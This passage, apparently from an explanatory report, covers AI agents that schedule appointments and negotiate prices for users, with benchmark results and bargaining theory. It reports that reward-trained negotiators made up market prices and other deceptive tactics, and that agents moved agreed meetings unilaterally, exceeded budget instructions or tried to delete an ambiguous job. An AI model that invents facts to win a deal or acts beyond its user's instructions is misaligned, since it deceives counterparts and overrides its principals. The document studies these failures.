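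Unlike the other two protocols, DSM also gives agents a reason to score honestly. Scores run from 0 for an impossible slot to 11 for a free one. If Ana's assistant gives Wednesday a 4, it gives up 11 − 4 = 7 "convenience points", which it gets back, sometimes with a bonus, only if the initiator picks Wednesday. An assistant that pretends every slot is very inconvenient therefore loses many points on the slots that aren't picked. The points are useful only in later negotiations, though, so they should work better among colleagues than between Ana and a clinic she may visit only once.

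### Measuring what the other side learns

*Valuations of Possible States*, or VPS, measures how much an exchange reveals about a calendar. In the simple form that Zou and colleagues use, an observer starts out completely uncertain about each slot, with a belief of 0.5 that the other person can attend. The leakage is the total distance that these beliefs move:

VPS = Σₖ |Bel(k) − 0.5|

where Bel(k) is the observer's belief about slot *k* after the exchange. If Ana's assistant sends all her costs, the clinic's agent knows for certain whether she can attend in each of the four slots, so the leakage is 4 × 0.5 = 2.0. In the yes-or-no exchange it learns about only Tuesday and Wednesday, which makes 1.0.

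| Exchange | Slot chosen | Total cost | Leakage about Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full costs | Thursday | 2 | 2.0 |
| Yes or no, in order | Wednesday | 3 | 1.0 |
| Two scored offers at a time | Wednesday | 3 | 1.0 |
| Three scored offers at once | Thursday | 2 | 1.5 |

With the three scored offers, the agents find the best slot without revealing Ana's whole calendar, because the clinic's agent doesn't ask about Friday, when the therapist is unavailable. But the offers reveal something about the therapist. With full costs, the clinic's agent reveals only that the therapist can make Thursday, a leakage of 0.5. The agent that answers the request therefore reveals four times as much as the agent that sends it.

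This simple count treats learning that Wednesday has an inconvenience score of 3 for Ana the same as learning that she is free. It also doesn't account for patterns, although an observer who learns that she is busy one Tuesday at 17:00 might guess that she is busy then every Tuesday. Farhadi and Jennings use a more flexible version, in which each person can weight the slots and say what they want each observer to believe. An employee might want to hide an afternoon's absence from the boss but let colleagues know about it so that they can help move the meeting.

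Savaux, Vion and colleagues (2016), in *DisCSPs with Privacy Recast as Planning Problems for Utility-based Agents*, instead assign a privacy loss to each revelation. In their example, a professor and two students look for a time to meet, and the meeting is worth 5 to each of them. Revealing whether they can make 8:00, 10:00 or 14:00 means a privacy loss of 1, 2 or 4 respectively. One student can make 10:00 and 14:00, so revealing both would mean a loss of 6, more than the meeting is worth. It would also achieve nothing, because no slot suits all three. The paper's agents give up when the expected privacy loss exceeds the benefit of a meeting. Ana's assistant could similarly stop after a few failed slots and ask her whether to go on or try another clinic.

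### How well language models coordinate

CalBench has 90 tasks, each with five agents whose private calendars have 16 slots. The agents have to schedule five meetings in sequence, with three participants in each. For each meeting, the agents first exchange messages. Agents outside the meeting can then move earlier commitments if someone has asked them to, and each participant separately writes the new meeting into its own calendar. The meeting counts only if all three choose the same slot and the earlier meetings are still consistent. In half of the tasks, the penalty for moving an event is the same for every event. In the other half, the penalty for moving an errand is 1, 2 or 3. Each group combines different models, so a model's results depend partly on its teammates.

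In the table, every column after the second covers tasks with varied costs. *Excess cost* is the disruption to an agent's user beyond what the best schedule would cause that user. A solver finds that schedule using every calendar. *Unfairness* is the average gap between an agent's excess cost and its group's average. Leakage is measured in slots beyond an allowance of five per agent in each game. Lower is better for excess cost, unfairness and leakage.

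| Model | Meetings scheduled, equal costs | Meetings scheduled, varied costs | Excess cost | Unfairness | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.7% | 84.2% | 0.43 | 0.91 | 12.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.9% | 81.7% | 0.36 | 0.75 | 8.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.2% | 78.5% | 0.59 | 0.72 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 83.2% | 76.8% | 1.49 | 1.38 | 4.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.0% | 77.0% | 0.24 | 0.63 | 3.5 |
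| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 93.3% | 79.3% | 0.53 | 0.66 | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.6% | 84.4% | 0.38 | 0.96 | 15.3 |

The models failed to schedule about 7% to 23% of their meetings. Some failures had lasting effects. In an earlier set of games, an agent using Qwen moved an agreed meeting without coordinating with the others, and the next three rounds failed.

Llama 4 Maverick's low excess cost is less impressive than it looks, because a meeting that the agents never schedule adds no cost. When Zou and colleagues counted only cases where an agent completed all its meetings, Llama's users bore avoidable costs 42% of the time, compared with 12% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The last three models in the table have only a third as many results as the others, so small differences between models probably mean little.

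The leakage figures are probably too low. After each round, the researchers asked the agents how their beliefs about the other calendars had changed, and counted only changes that made those beliefs more accurate. The estimate was about two and a half times as high when a separate model read the same messages. The main tests revealed no private details of events, such as the reason for an appointment.

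### Why more messages don't help

Agents that sent more messages didn't reliably find better schedules. With varied costs, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro both sent about 3.4 messages per scheduled meeting, but GPT-5.4 Mini's excess cost was four times as high. With equal costs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the most messages and came third on cost.

Many messages do little to help agents choose a time. In the earlier games, where every agent in a group used the same model, about 18% of the 36,858 messages were short confirmations. "Thursday works for me" is useful once, but the other agent also needs to know how Thursday compares with Wednesday. Another 19% of messages passed on a third agent's availability, which may help the group but also spreads information that the third agent had shared only with the sender.

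GPT-5.4 Mini often left out this comparison. In the varied-cost tasks, it proposed slots about as often as other models and reported its availability slightly more often. But it mentioned its own costs or constraints in only 6.3% of the messages that Zou and colleagues examined, compared with 29.2% for the others. It had low leakage but the worst fairness score. Its users' high excess cost suggests that they often bore too much of the disruption, although the fairness score alone could also mean that they bore too little.

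Ana could lose her dinner in the same way. If her assistant says only "Wednesday is possible", the clinic's agent has no reason to look for another day. Saying "Wednesday would be difficult, Thursday is easier" would reveal a little more about her week, but not whom she is meeting. Privacy doesn't have to make schedules unfair, since Llama 4 Maverick had both the lowest leakage and the best fairness score. The assistant should keep the reasons private but say which slots are inconvenient.

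First speakers also lost more privacy, leaking an average of 4.7 slots per meeting compared with 3.8 for the others, with no measurable reduction in cost. An assistant that opens the conversation could therefore ask for the clinic's free times instead of listing Ana's, since a clinic that takes bookings has to publish some of its free times anyway.

### When a fixed protocol is better

Zou and colleagues also ran the older protocols on the tasks. Two of the rows below are for DSM, one set to favour good schedules and the other to favour privacy. The figures are for varied costs.

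| Protocol | Meetings scheduled | Excess cost | Unfairness | Messages per meeting | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full costs (IMAP) | 100% | 0.32 | 0.67 | 2.0 | 12.4 |
| DSM, up to 12 offers at once | 99.1% | 0.46 | 0.82 | 2.8 | 23.6 |
| DSM, up to 2 offers at once | 48.9% | 2.08 | 1.87 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| Yes or no (SD-MAP) | 63.1% | 3.64 | 1.38 | 7.3 | 0.1 |

These leakage scores also exclude an allowance, so a zero doesn't mean the agents revealed nothing. Zou and colleagues calculated them differently from the models' scores, so they warn against comparing the two.

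Exchanging full costs clearly beats free conversation at getting meetings into calendars, and it needs fewer messages. It also had a lower excess cost than every model except Llama. The cost comparison isn't entirely fair, because the models were instructed not to reveal their exact costs and to describe difficulty only in words. This restriction doesn't explain why the models missed so many meetings, since agents don't need to know one another's costs to write down the same slot.

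A fixed format isn't enough by itself. The yes-or-no protocol scheduled fewer meetings than any of the models and caused more disruption, because it keeps agents from sharing the information they need when some meetings are harder to move than others. DSM with many offers leaked more than exchanging full costs did, partly because every offer reveals a slot that suits the initiator. Among agents that report honestly, there is little reason to prefer that setting to IMAP.

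Structure also helped in *MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, October 2026). The benchmark gave five agents private calendars and asked them to find 20 minutes when everyone was free. The agents couldn't move existing appointments, and each of the 200 problems had between two and five solutions. The agents either talked freely, talked with a structured memory of proposed and rejected slots, or used the memory and followed fixed stages: a rough search, specific proposals and a vote.

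| Model | Free conversation | With memory | With memory and stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 1% | 2% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 17% | 36.5% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 22.5% | 38% | 63% |
| Qwen-Plus | 13.5% | 40% | 63.5% |

The improvement didn't always require more text. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite used about half as much with memory and stages as with memory alone. Even the best result left more than a third of the problems unsolved, but a simple program could solve every problem by asking a yes-or-no question about each 20-minute window in turn, because every free slot is equally good.

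These models are small or fairly old, and their makers have since released more capable ones. The newest models would probably miss fewer meetings in free conversation, but a fixed protocol would still cost less to run and be easier to check. Since its messages contain only slots, scores and similar values, an agent can't use them to mention Ana's diagnosis or slip in an instruction.

Free-form conversation is better when the options aren't known in advance. The clinic might suggest a video session, a colleague who works on Fridays or a place on the cancellation list, none of which would appear in a table of rated time slots. Many small clinics also won't support a protocol. A sensible assistant could use its model to rate each slot based on Ana's calendar and habits, let ordinary code exchange the ratings where the clinic supports this, and return to conversation if no listed slot works.

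The code should also hold a slot while it waits, just as the ledger reserves money before a booking. In Modi and Veloso's protocol, an agent that accepts a proposal turns down conflicting requests until the initiator confirms or gives up.

### Secure computation

Cryptography can find a common slot without showing anyone the calendars. *Privacy-Preserving Inconsistency Measurement* (2025) describes *secure multi-party computation*, in which several parties calculate a result from their private data without revealing the data to one another. One form, *private set intersection*, finds the items that several private lists have in common. If Ana's assistant entered every slot she could make, and the clinic's agent did the same for the therapist, the agents would learn that Wednesday and Thursday are possible for both. A calculation that included costs could return only Thursday.

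Léauté and Faltings (2013), in *Protecting Privacy through Distributed Computation in Multi-agent Decision Making*, distinguish four things that such methods can hide:

- who is taking part
- which participants' decisions affect one another
- the details of each person's constraints, such as when they are free
- the final decision, from people it doesn't concern

For Ana and the clinic, only the details of their constraints need much protection. The other kinds of information need more protection in larger groups. In one of Léauté and Faltings' examples, a chief executive is scheduling one meeting with a journalist and another with the head of a different company. If the journalist's agent found out about the second meeting, the journalist might guess that the companies were planning to merge.

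In Léauté and Faltings's most private methods, agents combine encrypted tables of possible slots, and nobody can decrypt a value without help from all the others. This takes a lot of computation. Léauté and Faltings tested meetings between two people from a group of three, with eight possible slots. Of the methods that could schedule four meetings, the one that best protected constraints exceeded the ten-minute limit on larger problems. A lighter method, which hides values by adding random numbers, was ten to a hundred times faster but could leak some information. Today's computers are faster and a booking for two people is a small problem, so the time might be acceptable for Ana. Both sides would still need compatible software, which is probably the bigger obstacle.

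Privacy can also depend on the number of participants. A competing method that Léauté and Faltings tested provides no privacy when only two agents take part, as in Ana's booking, because it relies on a majority of participants not working together to uncover the data.

Even perfect encryption can't hide what the result implies. The clinic's agent knows that the therapist's cost is 0 for Tuesday and Wednesday and 1 for Thursday. If the calculation returns Thursday as the lowest-cost slot, the agent can infer that Ana has something on at 17:00 on both Tuesday and Wednesday. It could learn more by rerunning the calculation with one slot at a time, so Ana's assistant should limit the number of runs. The method also assumes that agents follow the protocol, and it can't verify that the costs they enter are true.

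## Bargaining over price and terms

The two agents can mostly cooperate on finding a time, but Ana's and the clinic's interests conflict on price, because whatever Ana saves on the session reduces what the clinic earns. Her assistant has to decide what to offer, how slowly to concede and when to try another clinic.

### Reservation prices and outside options

A *reservation price* is the worst price a party would still accept. Ana's is $90 and the clinic's is $60. The *zone of possible agreement* is the set of outcomes that both parties prefer to no deal, which here runs from $60 to $90.

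Reservation prices depend largely on *outside options*, meaning what each side could do without this deal. If Ana's assistant finds an equally good clinic that charges $70, she has no reason to pay this one more than $70. If the other clinic is across town and she would pay $8 to avoid the trip, her limit is $78. Likewise, if another patient would pay this clinic $80 for the same slot, its minimum rises to $80. No price then suits both sides, so the right result is no deal, and Ana should go across town.

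*Outcome optimality* is the share of the available value that an agent secured for its principal. With Ana's original limit and a price *p* between $60 and $90, it is

(90 − p) / 30

A price of $84 scores 0.2 for Ana, and a price of $75 scores 0.5. The clinic gets the rest, so its share at $84 is 0.8. Only someone who knows both sides' limits can calculate these scores. Ana knows only her own limit, so to her, $84 looks like $26 off the clinic's opening price of $110.

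### What bargaining theory predicts

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash asked what deal two rational people should reach and set out some conditions for the answer. No other deal should make one person better off without hurting the other. Two people in identical positions should gain equally. The units in which each person measures gains should make no difference, and neither should removing deals that the two would not have chosen anyway. Only one rule meets all these conditions, which is to choose the deal that maximises the product of the two gains. For Ana and the clinic, that product is

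(90 − p) · (p − 60)

The product of the two sides' gains is largest at $75, where each side gains $15 and the product is 225. At $84 the product is 6 × 24 = 144. If Ana has the equally good $70 alternative, her gain at price p becomes 70 − p, and the price that maximizes the product drops to $65.

Ariel Rubinstein reached essentially the same solution in 1982 by a different route, as Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) explain in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* In Rubinstein's model, two people take turns making offers, and delay makes a deal worth less to both. Suppose each round of delay leaves Ana with a fraction *a* of the value of a deal and the clinic with a fraction *c*. If the clinic makes the first offer, its share is

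(1 − a) / (1 − a · c)

If both fractions are 0.9, the clinic gets 53% of the $30, and the price is about $75.80. If Ana's fraction is only 0.8 because her knee hurts, the clinic gets 71%, and the price rises to about $81.40. Her assistant therefore shouldn't volunteer that she is in a hurry.

Both results assume that each side knows the other's limit. Suppose instead that Ana's assistant can make one final offer and thinks the clinic's minimum is equally likely to be $60 or $85. An offer of $86 would succeed either way and gain her $4. An offer of $61 would succeed half the time and gain her $29, or $14.50 on average. The assistant does better to offer $61, but if the minimum is $85, Ana and the clinic miss a deal that would have benefited both.

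Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no voluntary bargaining procedure can guarantee a deal whenever one would benefit both sides, unless an outsider subsidises it. The result applies when each side's limit is private and neither can be sure that a worthwhile deal exists. Each side can then gain by misstating its limit, and any procedure that removes this incentive either misses some good deals or needs a subsidy.

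*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) studies a neutral language model that mediates after learning both sides' interests from a short conversation. Such a model might find trades that two rival agents would miss, but either side could still exaggerate to it. An agent that always reaches a deal may be conceding too much, since good bargaining sometimes ends without one.

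### How well assistants represent their users

Microsoft published SocialReasoning-Bench in May 2026 to measure whether an agent gets a deal and how good that deal is. In the price task, a buyer's agent negotiates with a seller's agent over one product. The seller's private minimum is below the buyer's private maximum, but the seller's opening price is above that maximum. In the calendar task, the assistant receives a score between 0 and 1 for how much its user likes each time slot. The other agent has the opposite preferences and first requests a slot when the user is busy, although at least three slots are free on both calendars.

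Each negotiation lasts at most ten rounds. The counterpart always runs on Gemini 3 Flash, so differences in scores reflect the model under test. Outcome optimality is scored the same way for slots as for prices, with 1 for the user's favourite shared slot and 0 for the other side's favourite.

The second measure, *due diligence*, shows how often the agent's decisions match those of a competent representative, on a scale from 0 to 1. The representative is a fixed program that gathers the relevant information, opens with a position that favours its user, and gives ground only after better options have failed. This measure helps separate skill from luck. Combining the two scores gives four types of conduct, which could look like this in Ana's booking:

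| | Due diligence below 0.5 | Due diligence of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcome of 0.5 or more** | *Lucky*: accepts the clinic's first price, which happens to be $70 | *Robust*: checks other prices, opens low and settles at $70 |
| **Outcome below 0.5** | *Negligent*: accepts $88 without a counteroffer | *Ineffective*: checks prices and makes counteroffers, but still pays $88 |

Microsoft tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models completed nearly every task, but in the price task all four scored at or near zero for outcome, equivalent to Ana paying almost $90. GPT-4.1 was negligent in 95% of these tasks. The other three were ineffective in about 90%, meaning they generally made an effort but still got a bad price.

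The models did better on the calendar tasks. They were robust in more than half of them, and Gemini 3 Flash was robust in 90%. Microsoft also reports that the average calendar outcome was below the midpoint. Both can be true if many meetings were booked in slots that scored about 0.5 and most of the rest scored close to zero.

A user would have trouble noticing the bad prices. If the assistant reports "Physiotherapy booked, $88, within your limit", every statement is true, and Ana has the appointment she asked for. A developer who counts completed bookings would also record a success, and might prefer this assistant to one that sometimes ends a negotiation without booking.

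Telling the agents to consult every available source and to push for the best outcome helped, but not enough. GPT-5.4 improved most, by 0.21 on calendars and 0.12 on prices, while GPT-4.1 barely changed. In Ana's case, an improvement of 0.12 would be worth $3.60.

Microsoft also tested the agents against counterparts that tried to manipulate them, some with planned tactics such as pressure and others with strange, improvised ones. In the calendar task, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused with any frequency, and the other three models got substantially worse outcomes when they kept negotiating. Agents refused more often in the price task. When they didn't refuse, they did about as badly as against ordinary sellers, because those results were already too poor to fall much further. Microsoft suggests that bad intentions are harder to recognise in a social setting, such as a request for a meeting.

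### Why models give way

Some agents make a first offer too close to their own limit. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, by Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), reports that an untrained small model's first offer averaged 96% of its maximum. In 62% of its opening messages, the model also revealed that maximum or the fact that it had a budget limit. For Ana, 96% would mean an opening offer of $86. If the clinic then came down from $110 as fast as her assistant went up, they would meet at $98, which is over her limit. With an opening offer of $40, they would meet at $75.

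Opening prices seem to matter for larger models too. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) had models play both buyer and seller in 100 games with varying limits. The first price correlated with the final price at 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This doesn't prove that the first price caused the final one, but it suggests that an assistant shouldn't let the clinic's $110 anchor the negotiation.

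Another possible explanation is that models don't understand what the other side wants. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues at Salesforce tested this in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (May 2026). Agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, delivery date and warranty. Some received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. The main tests used Qwen3-235B, and a second set used DeepSeek-R1.

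When a deal has several terms, such knowledge should be valuable. Suppose the clinic has trouble filling its 16:00 slots, so it would accept $12 less for 16:00 than for 17:00. The earlier slot is worth only $4 less to Ana. Moving the session to 16:00 lowers her maximum to $86 and the clinic's minimum to $48, which leaves $38 to share instead of $30. At $67, each side gains $19, compared with $15 for a 17:00 session at $75.

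The agents with the lists understood the other side's priorities, as Cosentino and colleagues could see from the reasoning the models wrote before each offer. But these agents often conceded what the other side wanted without asking for much in return. When only the seller had the list, the buyer's average result rose by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the seller's fell by 0.04. The final price followed the opening price much more closely than it followed how much either side cared about price. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) similarly found that, in five models, the party with less information gained from its ignorance.

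Cosentino and colleagues then required each agent to write down what it would give and what it would ask for before every offer. Individual offers looked more sensible, but the deals were no more efficient. Among informed agents, the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%. Fixed formats may help agents reach an agreement more than they help them get a good one. In small tests by Albayaydh and Zhao, structured offers raised the rate of agreement to 100%, from 93–97% in free conversation.

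Predicting the other side's next move may be more useful than knowing its preferences. In Hua and colleagues' experiments, models that predicted the counterpart's next action more accurately also negotiated better, while accuracy about preferences made little difference. But telling the small model to write such predictions lowered its average score on four negotiation games from 0.45 to 0.35. Training it on examples that included GPT-5.2's predictions raised the score to 0.55, compared with 0.50 for examples without them.

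### Training a model to bargain

Hua and colleagues at Microsoft think models concede because developers train them to be open, agreeable and eager to reach consensus. In August 2026 they published a remedy, SocialRL, which trains a model on the quality of the deals it makes. They used a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, small enough to be cheap to run.

For price bargaining, the model first imitated examples of good negotiation, because on its own it almost never opened with a low offer. It then practised complete negotiations and received one score at the end of each, calculated with the same formula as outcome optimality, or zero if there was no deal. This training made the choices that led to higher scores more likely.

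| Model | Price task | Calendar task |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 0.174 | 0.301 |
| Qwen3-4B trained on that task | 0.838 | 0.540 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.804 | 0.673 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.767 | 0.573 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.727 | 0.643 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.985 | 0.702 |

After training, the model's first offer in the price task averaged 36% of its maximum, which for Ana would be about $32. It also stopped revealing the maximum. In a separate game based on classified advertisements, a seller listed an item at $275, and the buyer was aiming for $209. The untrained model opened at $209 and paid $275. The trained model offered $150 and then $165, rejected $250 and bought the item for $190.

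With calendar training, the model got the user's favourite slot in 38% of games, compared with 16% for a version trained only on prices, but it scheduled fewer meetings (74% compared with 92%). The reward encourages this trade-off because the worst shared slot scores zero, the same as no meeting. Ana would much rather have an inconvenient appointment than none, so a developer would need to score her booking differently.

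GPT-4.1 did far better here than in Microsoft's May benchmark, where its price outcomes were near zero. Hua and colleagues adapted their price task from that benchmark but don't explain the difference. Scores like these probably depend heavily on the counterpart and the setup, so they are more useful for comparing models within one test than for predicting what Ana would pay.

Newer models seem to bargain better. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had 18 models run a simulated business for a year and bargain with suppliers. Scores ranged from 0.596 for Kimi K2.6 to 0.811 for Claude Opus 4.7, compared with 0.50 for accepting every opening quote. Every model reached a deal in at least 96% of its completed negotiations with honest suppliers, so the share of deals was again almost no help in judging which model bargained best. Together with GPT-5.5's score of 0.985, these results suggest that near-zero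 outcomes are no longer typical of the strongest models.

### Whether tougher bargaining means lying

The small model learned some dishonest tactics. In the classified-advertisement game, the first stage of training raised the share of its messages that cited market prices from 4% to 30%. The game gave it no market prices, so it made some of them up. *Used Car Salesbots?* reports that training another small model, Qwen3-8B, to gain more from bargaining produced deceptive behaviour under several training setups.

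When an agent's score depends only on the deal, an invented rival offer that lowers the price earns the same reward as a true one. But most of the improvement that Hua and colleagues describe doesn't require lying. An assistant can open low, keep its limit private, concede slowly and refuse bad offers without saying anything false.

"This is my final offer" is harder to judge, because it is honest only if the assistant doesn't raise its offer later. After training, 13% of the small model's messages in that game contained phrases of this kind. Ordinary code could block any higher offer after a "final" one, and any claim about a competitor's price unless the assistant has a record of the quote. Developers could also penalize false statements during training, though they would need a reliable way to detect them.

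Ana's assistant also has to avoid being too trusting. If the clinic's agent says every nearby clinic charges $100, the assistant should check the claim before raising its offer.

Honest bargaining can still be too tough for the situation. Ana will see her physiotherapist in person, perhaps for months, so she may not want to open with an offer of $32. Microsoft acknowledges that its benchmark treats every counterpart alike, although pushing hard can damage a relationship worth more than the deal. Some people would happily pay $80 to a clinic they like and wouldn't want an assistant to bargain for another $5 off.

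### Trades between real people

The experiments so far used imaginary buyers and sellers. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which AI agents traded the real belongings of 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each person for under ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each agent had $100 to spend, and nobody could intervene once trading began.

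Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. Participants didn't know that the models differed. They later exchanged goods according to one of the all-Opus versions, in which agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

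Across all four versions, the same item sold for $2.68 more when Opus represented the seller and for $2.45 less when Opus represented the buyer. The average price was about $20, so these differences were 12–13%. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. In one example, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, while Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65.

People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. That split could easily be chance, but 28 people are too few to rule out that many people would notice a difference.

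Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect. Sellers who gave these instructions received about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from their higher asking prices. Buyers who gave them paid $0.56 more, which is consistent with no effect. The participants chose their own instructions, so those who asked for aggression may have differed in other ways. The finding also covers only two related models, and GPT-5.4 did respond to Microsoft's more detailed guidance.

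The sample limits what can be concluded from Project Deal about ordinary markets. The participants were volunteers from one AI company, trading inexpensive things with colleagues, and some asked their agents to be nice. Only 52 of the 69 finished the survey. A business with a strong interest in the outcome would probably push harder. Still, the price gap is fairly convincing because models were assigned at random. Forty-six percent of participants also said they would pay for such a service.

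### Stronger and weaker agents

If better agents get better prices, people with cheaper assistants could regularly pay more. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested nine models, including GPT-3.5, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, as buyers and sellers of electronics, vehicles and homes. Weak models buying from DeepSeek-R1 paid about 1–2% more than it paid when buying from itself. Weak sellers lost more, with GPT-3.5 receiving 14% less. These averages cover only the 39 combinations of product and budget that every pair of models handled successfully, and they mostly reflect home sales because the average price was over $1.4 million.

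Some agents also exceeded their users' budgets. Every buyer agent had instructions to reject deals above its budget, but Qwen2.5-7B accepted them in 11.8% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, and GPT-4o-mini in 0.4%. This happened only when the budget was below the retail price. An enforced spending cap would have stopped these purchases.

With larger budgets, the agents bargained less and got smaller discounts. This is partly because a buyer with less than the retail price can accept only a discount. But some agents paid more than the retail price after the seller asked for their budget and they revealed it. Ana's assistant should therefore treat her $90 as a maximum, not as the price it expects to pay.

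A model's general ability only partly predicts how well it bargains. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The weakest group of models agreed to a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of cases, while the strongest group never did. Among models from the same company, the more capable one tended to get a larger share, but this pattern did not hold across companies. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, the buyer got an average of 40% of the value with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. As a seller, Alibaba's strongest model kept only 27% of the value against strong models from the other two companies.

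Liang and Xu also varied how patient they told each agent to be. These differences accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the two sides split the value, much as Rubinstein's model would suggest. Each agent in these tests knew how patient the other had been told to be, but a clinic usually wouldn't know this about a user's assistant. A user can still influence the result by not telling the assistant that a booking is urgent when it isn't.

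The inequality may change. SocialRL brought a small model close to much larger ones, so good bargaining agents may become cheap. A clinic that charges everyone the same published price also removes most of the advantage of a better agent. But clinics could buy stronger agents too, and a clinic that negotiates with thousands of patients has more reason to pay for one than Ana does. If the losing side doesn't notice, as in Project Deal, complaints won't reveal the problem.

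### What a user can do

Ana can give her assistant a target as well as a limit, such as "aim for $70, and never pay more than $90". The limit could stay in the rule checker, where the model can't see it, so the assistant couldn't reveal the $90 or drift towards it. If the clinic refuses to go below $80, the assistant can report that price to Ana instead of walking away from a deal she would have accepted.

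She can also ask it to collect several offers before accepting one, because agents often don't do this by themselves. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market in which customers' agents ordered from restaurants and hired contractors. The models chose the first proposal they received 60–100% of the time. In some tests, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in every trial. GPT-4.1, the least biased model in one test, still chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13%. This does no harm when the offers are equally good, but an agent that accepts the first reply can't check whether they are. It also rewards clinics for answering quickly instead of charging less.

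When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that poor matches cluttered the agents' context and made a bad first proposal more likely. Ana's assistant could avoid both problems by asking three to five suitable clinics for a price, waiting until a fixed time and using ordinary code to sort the replies.

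Competition between clinics can replace some of the bargaining. Suppose three clinics with minimums of $60, $68 and $80 each submit one sealed price. The clinic with the lowest price wins but is paid the second-lowest price. If all three state their true minimums, Ana pays $68, less than the $75 she would pay under an even split with the first clinic. A clinic can't gain by overstating its minimum, because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it is paid. Language models don't always behave as this theory predicts. In Albayaydh and Zhao's auction tests, one model bid its true value in all 30 trials, while another usually came close but was exact in only one. Most clinics won't join an auction for a single session, though they may well answer a request for their best price.

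Finally, if Ana's provider offers several models, she can choose which one represents her. A stronger model from the same company is probably worth paying for when she is buying a car or a year of treatment, but for one physiotherapy session the extra cost may exceed the saving. To compare companies, she should look for results on price negotiations that report how much the buyer saved, because scores on general tests are a poor basis for comparison.

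## Deciding when to act and when to ask the user

Suppose the two agents have settled on Thursday at 17:00 for $75, and Ana is in a meeting. Her assistant can book the session now or ask her first. If it asks about everything, it wastes the time she hoped to save, but if it never asks, she may end up with a booking she doesn't want.

### A rule for interrupting

The standard way to decide whether to act or ask comes from Eric Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, which describes a scheduling assistant called LookOut. LookOut read the user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment for the user to edit, whichever had the highest *expected utility* (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability).

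If Ana's answer always prevents the mistake, her assistant should ask when the expected loss from a mistake exceeds the cost of interrupting her:

m · L > c

The assistant should ask the user when *mL* > *c*, where *m* is the probability of a mistake, *L* is the loss it would cause and *c* is the cost of the interruption. Suppose a wrong booking would cost Ana $90, counting a nonrefundable $75 and $15 for a wasted trip, and an interruption takes $2 worth of her attention. At a 5% chance of a mistake, the expected loss is $4.50, so the assistant should ask. At 1%, it is $0.90, so the assistant should book without asking. The two options are equally good at about 2.2%.

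When Ana hasn't asked for anything, the assistant can also do nothing. Suppose her doctor's email mentions physiotherapy, and the assistant considers booking a session. She wants one with probability *p*, in which case the booking saves her $10 worth of effort.

| Choice | Average value to Ana |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 |
| Ask | 10p − 2 |
| Book without asking | 10p − 90(1 − p) |

Asking is better than doing nothing if *p* is above 20%, and booking is better than asking only if *p* is above about 98%. LookOut used two thresholds like these, which users could set directly.

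How disruptive an interruption is also depends on what the user is doing. Horvitz found that people wanted more time before an offer of help when they were reading a longer message, so LookOut waited longer. It was also designed to limit the harm from its mistakes. When it couldn't work out which day an email referred to, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user.

### What the calculation leaves out

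Some mistakes can't sensibly be measured in money. If the assistant sends Ana's referral letter to the wrong clinic, no refund will undo that, so a designer might require approval for such actions whatever the result of the calculation. Other mistakes are easy to reverse. If the clinic allows free cancellation until Wednesday at 17:00, the assistant can book the session and tell Ana immediately, and she can cancel a wrong booking for free if she notices in time.

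The probability is also hard to estimate. The difference between 1% and 5% changes the answer, but an assistant would need records of many similar bookings to tell them apart. A model that has misunderstood a request may still be confident that it understood. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told a coding agent to "cancel my job". The agent found the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. If Ana has two appointments and says "cancel my appointment", a rule to ask whenever more than one fits would be safer than relying on the model's confidence.

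### Electric Elves and the user who doesn't answer

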